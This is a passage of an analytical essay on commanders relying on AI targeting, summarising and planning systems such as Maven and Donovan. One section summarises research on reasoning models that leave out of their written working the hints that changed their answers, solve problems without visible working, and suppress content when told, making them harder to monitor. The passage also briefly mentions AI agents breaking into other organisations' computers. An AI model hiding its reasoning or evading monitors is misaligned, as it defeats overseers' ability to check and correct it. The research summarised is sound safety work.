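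The judgment in List's trial suggests a limit to the protection that Kwik and Van Engers describe. Under its general rule, a commander who fails to demand fuller reports when he needs them cannot use that failure as a defence. By analogy, a commander who acted on an unexplained output without using the available reconnaissance could hardly plead that the error was impossible to foresee. But the rule depends on somebody being able to supply the missing facts, and an explanation of the output may not exist. If it did not, and the commander had tried every feasible check, any fault would more likely lie with whoever approved the system for that use.

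## What do commanders now receive from AI systems?

AI systems already give commanders possible targets, summaries of intelligence and draft plans. These outputs resemble things commanders relied on long before AI. A possible target is like an instrument reading, a summary is like a source's report, and a draft plan is like a staff estimate. They differ in how much anyone can check before acting on them.

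### The Maven Smart System

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the system as a single display that combines live data from drones, radar, satellites and text.

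*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Project Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq War. During the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran, U.S. Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the deputy defense secretary told Pentagon leaders that year that Maven would become a permanent programme across the military.

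The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 measures labour and is of little help in judging how often a target was wrong. Some of the 2,000 could presumably also have noticed mistakes. The one officer who doubted the target before the Belgrade bombing had learned of it by chance, and that kind of chance discovery is less likely with only 20 people.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, draws on four years of watching the corps experiment with AI. According to Pfaff, machines now do much of the sorting and matching, so the staff spend less time assembling a picture of the battlefield and more time deciding what it means and how much risk to accept.

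Other armed forces have similar software. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and recommend actions. In Gaza, Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They also think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

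### Detections

A detection is a claim that something is present, such as a tank in an image. Pfaff notes that an operator can look at the same sensor data and see whether the software is right, although this is often harder than it sounds. People can also use such checks to keep a record of errors. The first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Bot Mutiny cites at second hand.

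A commander can receive a correct detection of a vehicle and still not know whether the people in it are combatants. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, Shabibi reports.

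The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it. The detection could not show this, just as Colonel Klein's video at Kunduz could not show whether the people around the tankers were fighters.

### Would officers catch a wrong detection?

Operators may accept a wrong detection even when they could check it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying too much on automated advice. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when it deserves trust. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for both among cadets at West Point, which trains future U.S. Army officers, and compared them with members of the public who took the same test in 2022.

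All 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course were invited, and 236 took part for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, five of them harder than the rest. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and parts of the picture were obscured.

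In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Some rounds included no advice, as a control.

The researchers' main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9 percent, including rounds in the total where the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the public followed it 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge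 of AI.

The groups hardly differed on algorithm aversion, at 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets, but these figures are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet they counted 516 rounds for the cadets, almost every round that included AI advice. There would have been about 524 of those, since 236 cadets each judged five easier aircraft and four of the nine conditions included advice. The advice should have agreed with the cadet in many of these rounds. The researchers may therefore have counted cadets who were already right, and sensibly kept their answer, as rejecting correct advice.

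The result on automation bias is more reliable but also has limits. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment. The adjusted estimates allow for this, but they cannot fully remove the effect of the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. The researchers argue that the delay doesn't matter because identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. It doesn't, but people's willingness to believe an AI could still have changed. The researchers do not claim to have proved that military training made the difference, and cadets answering a 12-minute survey are in a very different situation from commanders in a war.

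Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, which is reasonable if such descriptions are true. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets could not know that. A commander who is told that a system has passed its tests may be in the same position.

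### Civilian deaths in Somalia and Iran

The researchers knew the right answer to every question they asked, but outsiders studying a real campaign usually do not even know which strikes involved AI, because the Pentagon rarely says. So Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017.

The comparison uses casualty records from Airwars, which collects and grades local reports of civilian deaths. In *US Forces in Somalia*, Airwars includes a death in its main estimate if it considers the reporting at least fair or if American forces have confirmed the death. It estimates that the campaign has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while the United States has confirmed five civilian deaths. Any result therefore depends heavily on which count one accepts.

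Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars recorded 64 strikes that killed at least 25 civilians in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes that killed at least 79 in the two years after. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed civilians at the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to both increases, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

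But the rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised the number of deaths without AI. The effects are even harder to separate because about nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules.

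Airwars concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Its figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. The low accuracy figures for early Maven do not settle the question either, because they concern unfamiliar terrain, whereas the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from Somalia. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Testing that claim would require comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and only the Pentagon has the records to do that.

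A single strike can be easier to trace. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March, American newspapers reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to those reports, officers had used outdated intelligence from when the school building was part of the base. If so, the error was much like the outdated embassy address in the Belgrade case.

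The reports did not establish that AI had selected the school. Central Command used Maven heavily, so it is reasonable to ask whether the software displayed or passed on the old data. But software can repeat an outdated record without any AI judging what the building was, and officers with paper files could have made the same mistake.

### Summaries

Software that summarises intelligence does some of the work that Hut 3 did for Ultra's recipients. Pfaff describes object-based production, in which a system gathers everything known about a person, place or thing into one digital "bucket". An officer who opens the entry for a bridge might find satellite images, intercepted signals and logistics reports together.

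This saves much searching, but it can make interpretation hard to tell from evidence. In Pfaff's opening example, a model detects that some enemy armoured vehicles are too spread out for defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. Soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defences. The model searches earlier reports for a precedent and revises its analysis of the enemy's intent as more data arrive. An officer can check the vehicles' spacing against the sensor data, but the enemy's intent is an inference, and a summary that presents both with the same confidence would hide the difference. Hut 3's staff avoided this problem by labelling their own guesses and remarks.

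If a summary linked to the original reports, an officer could check whether it represented them fairly. The links would help less in finding what the summary left out, because the officer would have to read everything the system had read. They also would not show whether the reports were true.

### Why a good record says less about a plan

Plans and forecasts are harder still to check. Pfaff argues that a record of reliability is a good basis for trusting software that identifies vehicles, because each answer can be checked. Nobody can check a proposed plan this way before carrying it out. Even afterwards, the result may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed.

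Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, involves deception and changes of mind, and more data may not resolve it.

Some philosophers and designers would justify trust in software with four kinds of evidence: tests that the model is correct, tests that it works in varied conditions, its history of success and failure, and the judgement of experts. Pfaff thinks this evidence is not enough for advice in war, because past performance offers little assurance in new situations and an accurate output may still be useless. When people have nothing to compare a plan with, they tend to trust it if it matches their experience, which can reinforce their biases.

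The argument is stronger for plans than for forecasts. Eisenhower could not check a weather forecast in advance either, but he tested his forecasters every week. A staff could test an AI system's forecasts of enemy action in the same way. If the enemy attacked about seven times in ten when the system gave a 70 percent chance of attack, its forecasts would deserve some trust. These records would be harder to interpret than weather records, because a general who believes a warning may send reinforcements, and the enemy may then call off the attack, making a good forecast look wrong.

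When a system proposes several plans, the staff sees the outcome of only the one the commander chose. Suppose one system's plans succeed 60 percent of the time and another's 50 percent. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference dependably would require nearly 400 comparable operations with each system. No army fights that many similar campaigns. Simulated campaigns would help only if the simulation were realistic, and few combat models have been adequately validated.

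A general cannot know in advance whether a human staff's plan will work either, so Pfaff's argument does not by itself show that AI plans are worse than human ones. But it does weaken one defence of relying on AI plans, namely that a good enough record can take the place of an explanation.

Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the conditions it has to work in. Pfaff would test whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations and improves decisions through feedback. Another of Pfaff's standards is "cognitive resonance", which other researchers define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. Commanders should be wary of that standard, because MACV's estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam matched its commander's preferences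 very well.

### Language models on the staff

The War College has tested such planning advice with officers. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report on trials with staff from the U.S. Army headquarters that supports operations across North America. The language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember material beyond the limited amount of text they could handle at once. Pfaff describes the same weakness in Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI. When asked to allow for terrain or movement rates, it would guess an answer instead of working one out.

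In July 2025 the War College ran a war game about the Pacific for officers on a course for theatre army staffs. One team had an AI system, Donovan, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier trials. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the first recommendation anchored the team's thinking, and that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

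A staff can work out before an operation whether it has enough ships or fuel, so the flaw was not one of Pfaff's mysteries. The U.S. Army's planning procedure requires staffs to test every plan for feasibility. The team could have run that test at the start, but evidently put it off because the plan looked finished.

In another exercise that month, Army strategists drew up a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf say Donovan missed it because generative AI fundamentally cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the students left out Taiwan too, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. Pfaff, by contrast, thinks AI is particularly useful for suggesting explanations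 of unexpected events.

Other trials have gone better. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), AI increased planners' output and helped novices apply doctrine more deeply in a war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025. The Marine Corps' staff college gave a few students a language model in four planning exercises, and a teacher and a graduate concluded in War on the Rocks that planning teams should reorganise to make better use of it.

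GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time of the July 2025 game, and later models are much more capable. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that in early 2026 four commercial models passed the War College's oral examination for senior officers without having seen the core course materials. The examiners could question the models and judge how well they discussed strategy, but could not test whether their advice would work in battle.

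Colonel Ryan Bell's staff in one American brigade spent a year adding language models to its planning, with a separate bot for each section, and used them in an exercise in April 2026. The staff found the bots useful but did not let them develop courses of action. Bell's reason, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), was that the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Better models, or a connection to mapping software, could remove that objection but not Pfaff's, because a model that handled terrain perfectly could still propose a plan that nobody could compare with a right answer.

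## Does it matter if nobody can explain the output?

Pfaff doubts that a good record can replace an explanation when the output is a plan. Several philosophers think people expect too much of explanations. They argue that soldiers and doctors have long relied on things nobody could explain, and that a machine that gives good results should not have to meet a stricter standard.

### Dogs and their handlers

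Wood puts predictability before explanation but does not demand perfect prediction. If a unit sends a drone to map a network of tunnels, nobody can say exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is down there. The same would be true of a human scout. Wood thinks the useful question is what the drone will do if it meets a particular situation.

Wood's model is the combat assault dog, which trains for a long time with a handler who comes to know it very well. The handler cannot look into the dog's mind, but can usually tell when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know far more about what drives dogs in general and still predict this one less well. Wood's own Labrador, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, one of which means he has smelled food and hopes to find it before Wood stops him. Wood could describe all six to a stranger, but a stranger told that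 Buddy was sniffing faster would not know his normal speed.

Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heat maps showed which parts of a photograph of a dog an AI system had relied on. The map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute. An operator who saw only the husky map might have found it convincing. Wood also worries that armies will treat explanations as a formality and let people with little training operate any system that provides one. He points out that the Aegis system on *Vincennes* was probably not opaque in principle, but the crew still shot down the airliner.

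Wood thinks engineers do need explanations, both to design a system and to find out why it went wrong. His argument that users can manage without them therefore does not extend to everyone. The captain of a warship could manage without seeing the deck-tilt equation, but the Bureau of Ordnance could not have warned crews about the computer's errors if nobody had understood how the computer worked.

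In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) says a good handler of an AI system would take part in its training, try to trick or break it, and stay involved when technicians repaired it. An army could not buy a finished system and expect to use it well, just as someone who buys a trained dog cannot expect it to obey at once. Wood also lists ways the comparison with dogs fails. The same software can run on many machines, so a single fault spreads to all of them, and an enemy can jam it or corrupt its training data. Soldiers may also become too fond of a machine that is supposed to be expendable, as when one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot.

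The comparison with a sniffer dog and its handler works best for a machine that one soldier watches at work every day. It is much weaker for advice to a commander, who may see only a few major plans in a year and cannot easily judge them even afterwards. The software may also have changed since the last plan. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing it. A commander may therefore never use one version long enough to learn how to interpret its output.

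### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. For half a century they have given patients lithium to stabilise their moods, and how it works is still uncertain. They had good evidence that both drugs helped, and London thinks this was enough to justify prescribing them.

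He adds that doctors have sometimes done harm by trusting an explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than those who took neither. London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than theory where people understand causes as poorly as they do in much of medicine. Some patients would die if doctors preferred a less accurate system because it was easier to understand.

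He thinks that regulators should approve even an accurate system only for particular decisions, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and that trials should compare it with ordinary care. In one of his examples, software that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. The ratings were right because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger.

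London uses the case to show the importance of matching a system to its task. But researchers spotted the pattern the software had learned because a simpler model had produced it as a rule that a doctor could read, so the case is also a good argument for having some systems that people can understand.

In the medical debate, whether an AI system must be explainable often depends on how much it does by itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. A commander with a decision-support system is more like a doctor who receives advice from AI, provided there is time to consider it.

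London's argument carries over fairly well to detections, which staffs can test in large numbers. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* tests without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 faultless tests are good evidence of an error rate below one in a thousand. But an enemy will deliberately try to create conditions unlike those of the tests, which bacteria don't do even when they become resistant to drugs. And no army could run anything like a clinical trial of a campaign plan.

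### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

John Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people hold algorithms to a higher standard of explanation than human decision-makers. Nobody can trace a judge's decision through the judge's brain. People who ask for an explanation want to know what the judge believed and was trying to achieve, and which facts counted. Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms' decisions should be explained in the same way. Rules that required an account of an algorithm's inner workings would set a standard that no human decision-maker could meet.

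The argument from precedent needs more support than Zerilli and colleagues provide. An officer who recommends attacking before noon because the river will rise in the afternoon has given the sort of reason they have in mind, but a program that just marks one of three plans as the best has given no reason at all. A commander could therefore accept their whole argument and still refuse to act on the program's choice.

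Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that in some situations people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from other people. They apply this to automated transport, where the reason is easy to see. If a human driver brakes suddenly on an empty road, most people will be satisfied to hear that the driver thought a child was about to run out. But the maker of an automated car needs to know which part of the design caused the mistake, because every car with the same software might repeat it and the maker can change the design.

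People also have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong. A commander knows that tired officers get careless and that ambitious ones play down risks. Much less of this experience applies to AI systems, whose errors can be very unlike a person's. For example, a system might find evidence of a flute in a picture of a husky, which a person would not do. It is reasonable to ask for more explanation from a system whose mistakes are harder to foresee, though those mistakes may become easier to foresee as armies gain experience with particular systems.

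### What people did with the explanations

The commanders in the historical cases often lacked an explanation, but somebody else usually had one and could use it to find a mistake. A targeting specialist could have objected to the method behind the Belgrade coordinates. A chemical-weapons specialist could have asked why Iraq would keep nerve agent in glass. Someone who understands the reasoning can sometimes catch a source's first error, before its track record reveals any weakness.

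Someone could also defend the output to doubters. Nicholas Carroll argues in The Forge (2026), an Australian defence publication, that commanders must be able to justify their decisions to superiors, political leaders and the public, and that unexplained AI advice puts this at risk. The Australian forces' ethics doctrine also requires commanders to be able to justify their decisions in this way.

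Carroll's point is sound, but a commander can justify relying on an output without being able to explain it. Eisenhower could have defended postponing D-Day by citing the forecasters' record over two days, although he could not have explained how upper-air measurements helped them predict a storm. If a critic had then asked why they expected a storm, Eisenhower could have sent for Stagg to explain. A commander relying on advice that nobody can explain could also cite its record, but nobody could give the critic the reasons for the advice.

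Explanations also help to settle who was at fault, as they did after the Belgrade bombing. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. They wrote after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

Wood thinks it is simple to decide who is to blame. The handler of an AI system is responsible for the harm it does, just as a dog's handler is responsible if the dog attacks the wrong person, because knowing when to release it is the handler's job. An officer can order the handler to use the system, but in Wood's view the handler must refuse if it would endanger too many civilians. This gives investigators somebody to hold responsible. It is fair only if the handler had the training and authority that Wood describes, and an officer who received the software from a contractor last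 month might have neither. Blaming the handler also doesn't show engineers what to repair.

### Asking a person and asking a model

A commander who doubts a staff officer's advice can ask for the reasons. This check is useful but unreliable, because people often do not know why they reached a conclusion. In an experiment published in 2005 by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the switch and explained a choice they had never made. Some mentioned details that only the face they had rejected had.

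People also lie, or give the answer their superiors want. An officer on Westmoreland's staff could have given respectable reasons for leaving the militia out of the count and not mentioned the ceiling on the total.

Questioning can still help, because the answers contain claims that somebody can check. If an officer recommends a ford because the water there is shallow, a patrol can measure it. The depth matters whether or not it was the officer's real reason. A commander can also question a second officer separately, see whether the first officer's story changes, or ask what would have led to a different recommendation.

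A language model will answer such questions too, usually at length. Researchers call its account faithful if it describes what produced the output. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this on models that write out their working before they answer. It added hints to test questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the working mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, but the experiment showed that fluent, relevant working could leave out something that had changed the answer.

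An explanation that doesn't give the real reason for a recommendation can still be useful if it contains a good argument. A staff can measure the depth of a ford whether a model or an officer recommended it. But the false explanation can mislead them later. Suppose a model recommends a ford because it was the first option in the list, but gives the shallow water as its reason. A patrol confirms the depth, and the crossing succeeds. The staff now believe that the model judges rivers well, and next time they may trust it when the first option is a bad one.

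The people with the switched photographs also gave unfaithful accounts, so this problem is not limited to machines. Part of the difference is that a commander may have worked with an officer for years and know which subjects make that officer evasive. Wood admits that sincerity, one basis of trust between people, may have no real equivalent in an AI system.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

The reasoning a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. In 2025, reading it looked like one of the better ways to supervise AI. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity to look for signs that a model intended to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would escape notice and that the opportunity might not last.

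In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their working. OpenAI welcomed this limitation because a model that cannot control its working will find it harder to keep something out of it.

Later that year, another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), gave a worse outlook. It examined two abilities that could make written working less informative: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what the working contained. The first improved as models became better at predicting text. The second could increase when developers trained models with rewards or on text produced by other models. The researchers consider these abilities imperfect measures of how well people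 can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written working to become harder as models become more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 after testing models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

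In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the hardest that any earlier model had solved would take such a student about six.

A war plan involves more than mathematics, but much of a staff's arithmetic would fit into 40 minutes. A model might therefore work out whether a plan was feasible without leaving any working for an officer to read. The staff can still ask for the calculation in writing and redo it. They can't check a judgement about what the enemy intends in this way, because the reasoning is most of what they would want to examine.

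These results show what models can do, which may differ from what they usually do. AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written working. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models leave things out without being told to. Besides reading this working, developers can monitor a model's actions or the activity inside its network, and better methods for reading that activity could supply some of the missing explanations.

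Even when an AI system's reasoning is visible and honest, it may go unread by any person. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically have one AI system review the actions and reasoning of another. A commander whose staff did the same would be relying on a second system that nobody could fully explain.

### Hunches, gears and decrypts

The claim that past commanders could always find someone who could explain the output fits some cases much better than others. It fits Ultra, because recipients could have questions sent back to Hut 3.

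An officer using the rangekeeper, one of the Navy's fire-control machines, could trace its answer back to the courses and speeds the crew had entered. Anyone who knew about the cam in the later Computer Mark 1 could predict the machine's errors at short range. Testers could have found the same fault without looking inside, but only if they had thought to test below 1,500 yards. An explanation of how a machine works shows people where to look for failures, and can do so before any occur.

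An experienced officer's intuition, which the U.S. Army accepts as a basis for decisions, is the best counterexample. An officer may sense that a quiet village is dangerous when nobody, including the officer and the commander, can say why. Wood and Rebera value such judgements highly and observe that a veteran commander may decide soundly and with little effort where a novice would struggle.

Wood and Rebera also claim that human judgement can do things AI systems cannot, because nobody can write it down as rules. If anyone could, they say, programmers would already have built it into the systems. This argument is weak, because modern AI systems learn from examples and are useful largely for picking up patterns that nobody has managed to write down. A veteran's intuition is like a trained network in this respect, so it is a difficult case for people who think AI is completely different.

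Drugs of unknown mechanism are a counterexample from outside war. Nobody can tell a patient why lithium works, but a doctor can explain why people believe that it works, because somebody designed a trial that others can examine.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein suggested two conditions for trusting an intuition that a person cannot explain. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain patterns, and the person must have had a long time to learn them, with clear feedback about mistakes. An officer who has patrolled the same villages for a year may meet both conditions, and so may an AI system that has learned to recognise vehicles from many thousands of labelled pictures. A general's hunch about how an enemy will react to a surprise offensive probably does not meet them, and an AI system's forecast of the same thing probably does not either.

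Applying this standard equally to humans and AI removes much of the unfairness that Zerilli and colleagues complain of. AI still has to meet the standard, which also suggests that armies should have done more to check some of the human judgements they accepted without an explanation.

### When a commander might use such a system anyway

Wood and Rebera propose that, other things being equal, commanders should not use systems that nobody can explain. They treat opacity as a drawback that a commander should accept only for a good reason. A commander who does not understand roughly how a system behaves and what mistakes it might make should not use it at all. Wood's earlier paper was less cautious, and warned mainly against overstating the importance of explanations.

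They think the best reason to hand a task to an opaque system is that the commander is about to run out of judgement, which they treat as a limited supply that hard decisions use up and rest restores. In their example, an enemy is gathering aircraft and troops near a border. The commander can handle the present threat, but she expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front or begins sabotage behind her lines. Simpler software cannot help enough, and her colleagues are just as busy. She may then hand a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles, to an opaque system so that she can think about the rest.

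Missile defence is a sensible task to give an opaque system, because it is urgent and armies can test the system in advance. But the Patriot crews had a system for this task, and the hard part was noticing when it was wrong. Checking an opaque system also takes judgement, so handing over a task saves less effort than it seems to.

Wood and Rebera also say that a commander who has delegated tasks to such a system should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. They mean this to stop people from relying on AI out of habit and losing their own skills. It seems a dangerous rule in war, because the commander would have little judgement left to deal with a surprise and would be least able to notice that the system had made a mistake.

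## Does it matter if one system is source, instrument and staff at once?

When a tired commander misses a mistake, someone or something else has to catch it. Past commanders depended on many things they could not check, but those things were largely separate. A pilot could check a decrypt by flying over the woods it named. NORAD's screens could show an attack while satellites detected nothing. A logistician could tell a general there was too little fuel for a plan the operations staff liked. According to one objection to the argument from precedent, this separation made the dependence tolerable. Commanders could notice when answers conflicted, even though they could not see how each source, instrument or staff section had reached its answer.

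A single AI system can now do much of the work of source, instrument and staff. Pfaff describes machines that classify images, detect anomalies, match them with other data and sometimes suggest explanations or courses of action. Without AI, separate staff sections would deal with electromagnetic signals, supply movements and radio traffic, then compare their findings in a series of briefings. Pfaff considers this slow process a weakness because it gives the enemy time to act. But the briefings also gave one section a chance to tell another that its conclusions did not fit the other evidence.

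Suppose software mistakes a line of fuel trucks for mobile air-defence launchers. It infers that the launchers are protecting a nearby headquarters and proposes bombing it. The detection, the interpretation and the plan agree only because the second and third depend on the first. A logistics officer who was tracking the trucks separately might have objected.

The American armed forces are moving towards fewer and larger systems. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Drones and radars still fail in different ways, so their data can still conflict, and an officer can compare the two if the display keeps them separate. The danger comes when software merges the data into one conclusion before anyone has looked at it.

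Commanders in the past did not always rely on independent sources, instruments and staff either. At General Bradley's headquarters, Ultra guided how the staff read everything else, and the British wrote the reports that Germany received from every one of its agents in Britain. Both arrangements ended badly for those who relied on them, which supports the objection to relying on a single system.

### Grant's plan and Sherman's doubts

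In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) propose restoring the division by having several independently developed AIs check one another. Andrew Hill holds a chair at the U.S. Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer. They expect advanced AI to give commanders excellent advice that nobody can fully explain.

Hill and Blair begin with the Union's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, a Confederate city on the Mississippi, during the American Civil War. The campaign had stalled, so General Ulysses Grant decided to leave his supply depots behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate, General William Sherman, thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair think AI will propose plans that seem as wrong to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman, and they expect the most creative plans to be the hardest to understand.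 In 2016, for example, Go masters at first dismissed one of the AlphaGo program's moves against the champion Lee Sedol as a mistake.

Unlike a commander given unexplained advice, Sherman understood Grant's plan well enough to say what was wrong with it, and he knew and trusted Grant. He was also following an order, and Grant was responsible for the decision. A general who approves an AI system's plan is responsible for the decision, as Grant was, but knows less about the plan and its source than Sherman did. Vicksburg is also only one success, and a case in which a general abandoned his supplies and lost his army would support the opposite conclusion just as vividly.

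### What artillery crews check

Hill and Blair take their safeguard from field artillery, which fires only when separately calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. They propose that several AIs analyse the same problem and that people trust the advice if the answers are similar, a method they call calibration by consensus. If the answers differed, a person would look for bias or faulty data, which they call calibration by disagreement. Only advice that passed these checks would reach the commander. Without the checks, Hill and Blair argue, human supervisors will either approve everything or slow the machines down to human speed.

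*Firing Charts*, a chapter of a U.S. Army gunnery manual, describes how artillery soldiers check each other's work. In a manual fire direction centre, one soldier keeps the main chart and another keeps a second one. Both measure the range and direction from the guns to the same point. Their results can differ by up to 30 metres in range and 3 mils in direction (about 15 metres at a range of five kilometres) before they look for an error. They check at least two points, because a gun position plotted wrongly on one chart can cancel out a direction line drawn wrongly on the other, so that the charts agree at a single point although both are wrong.

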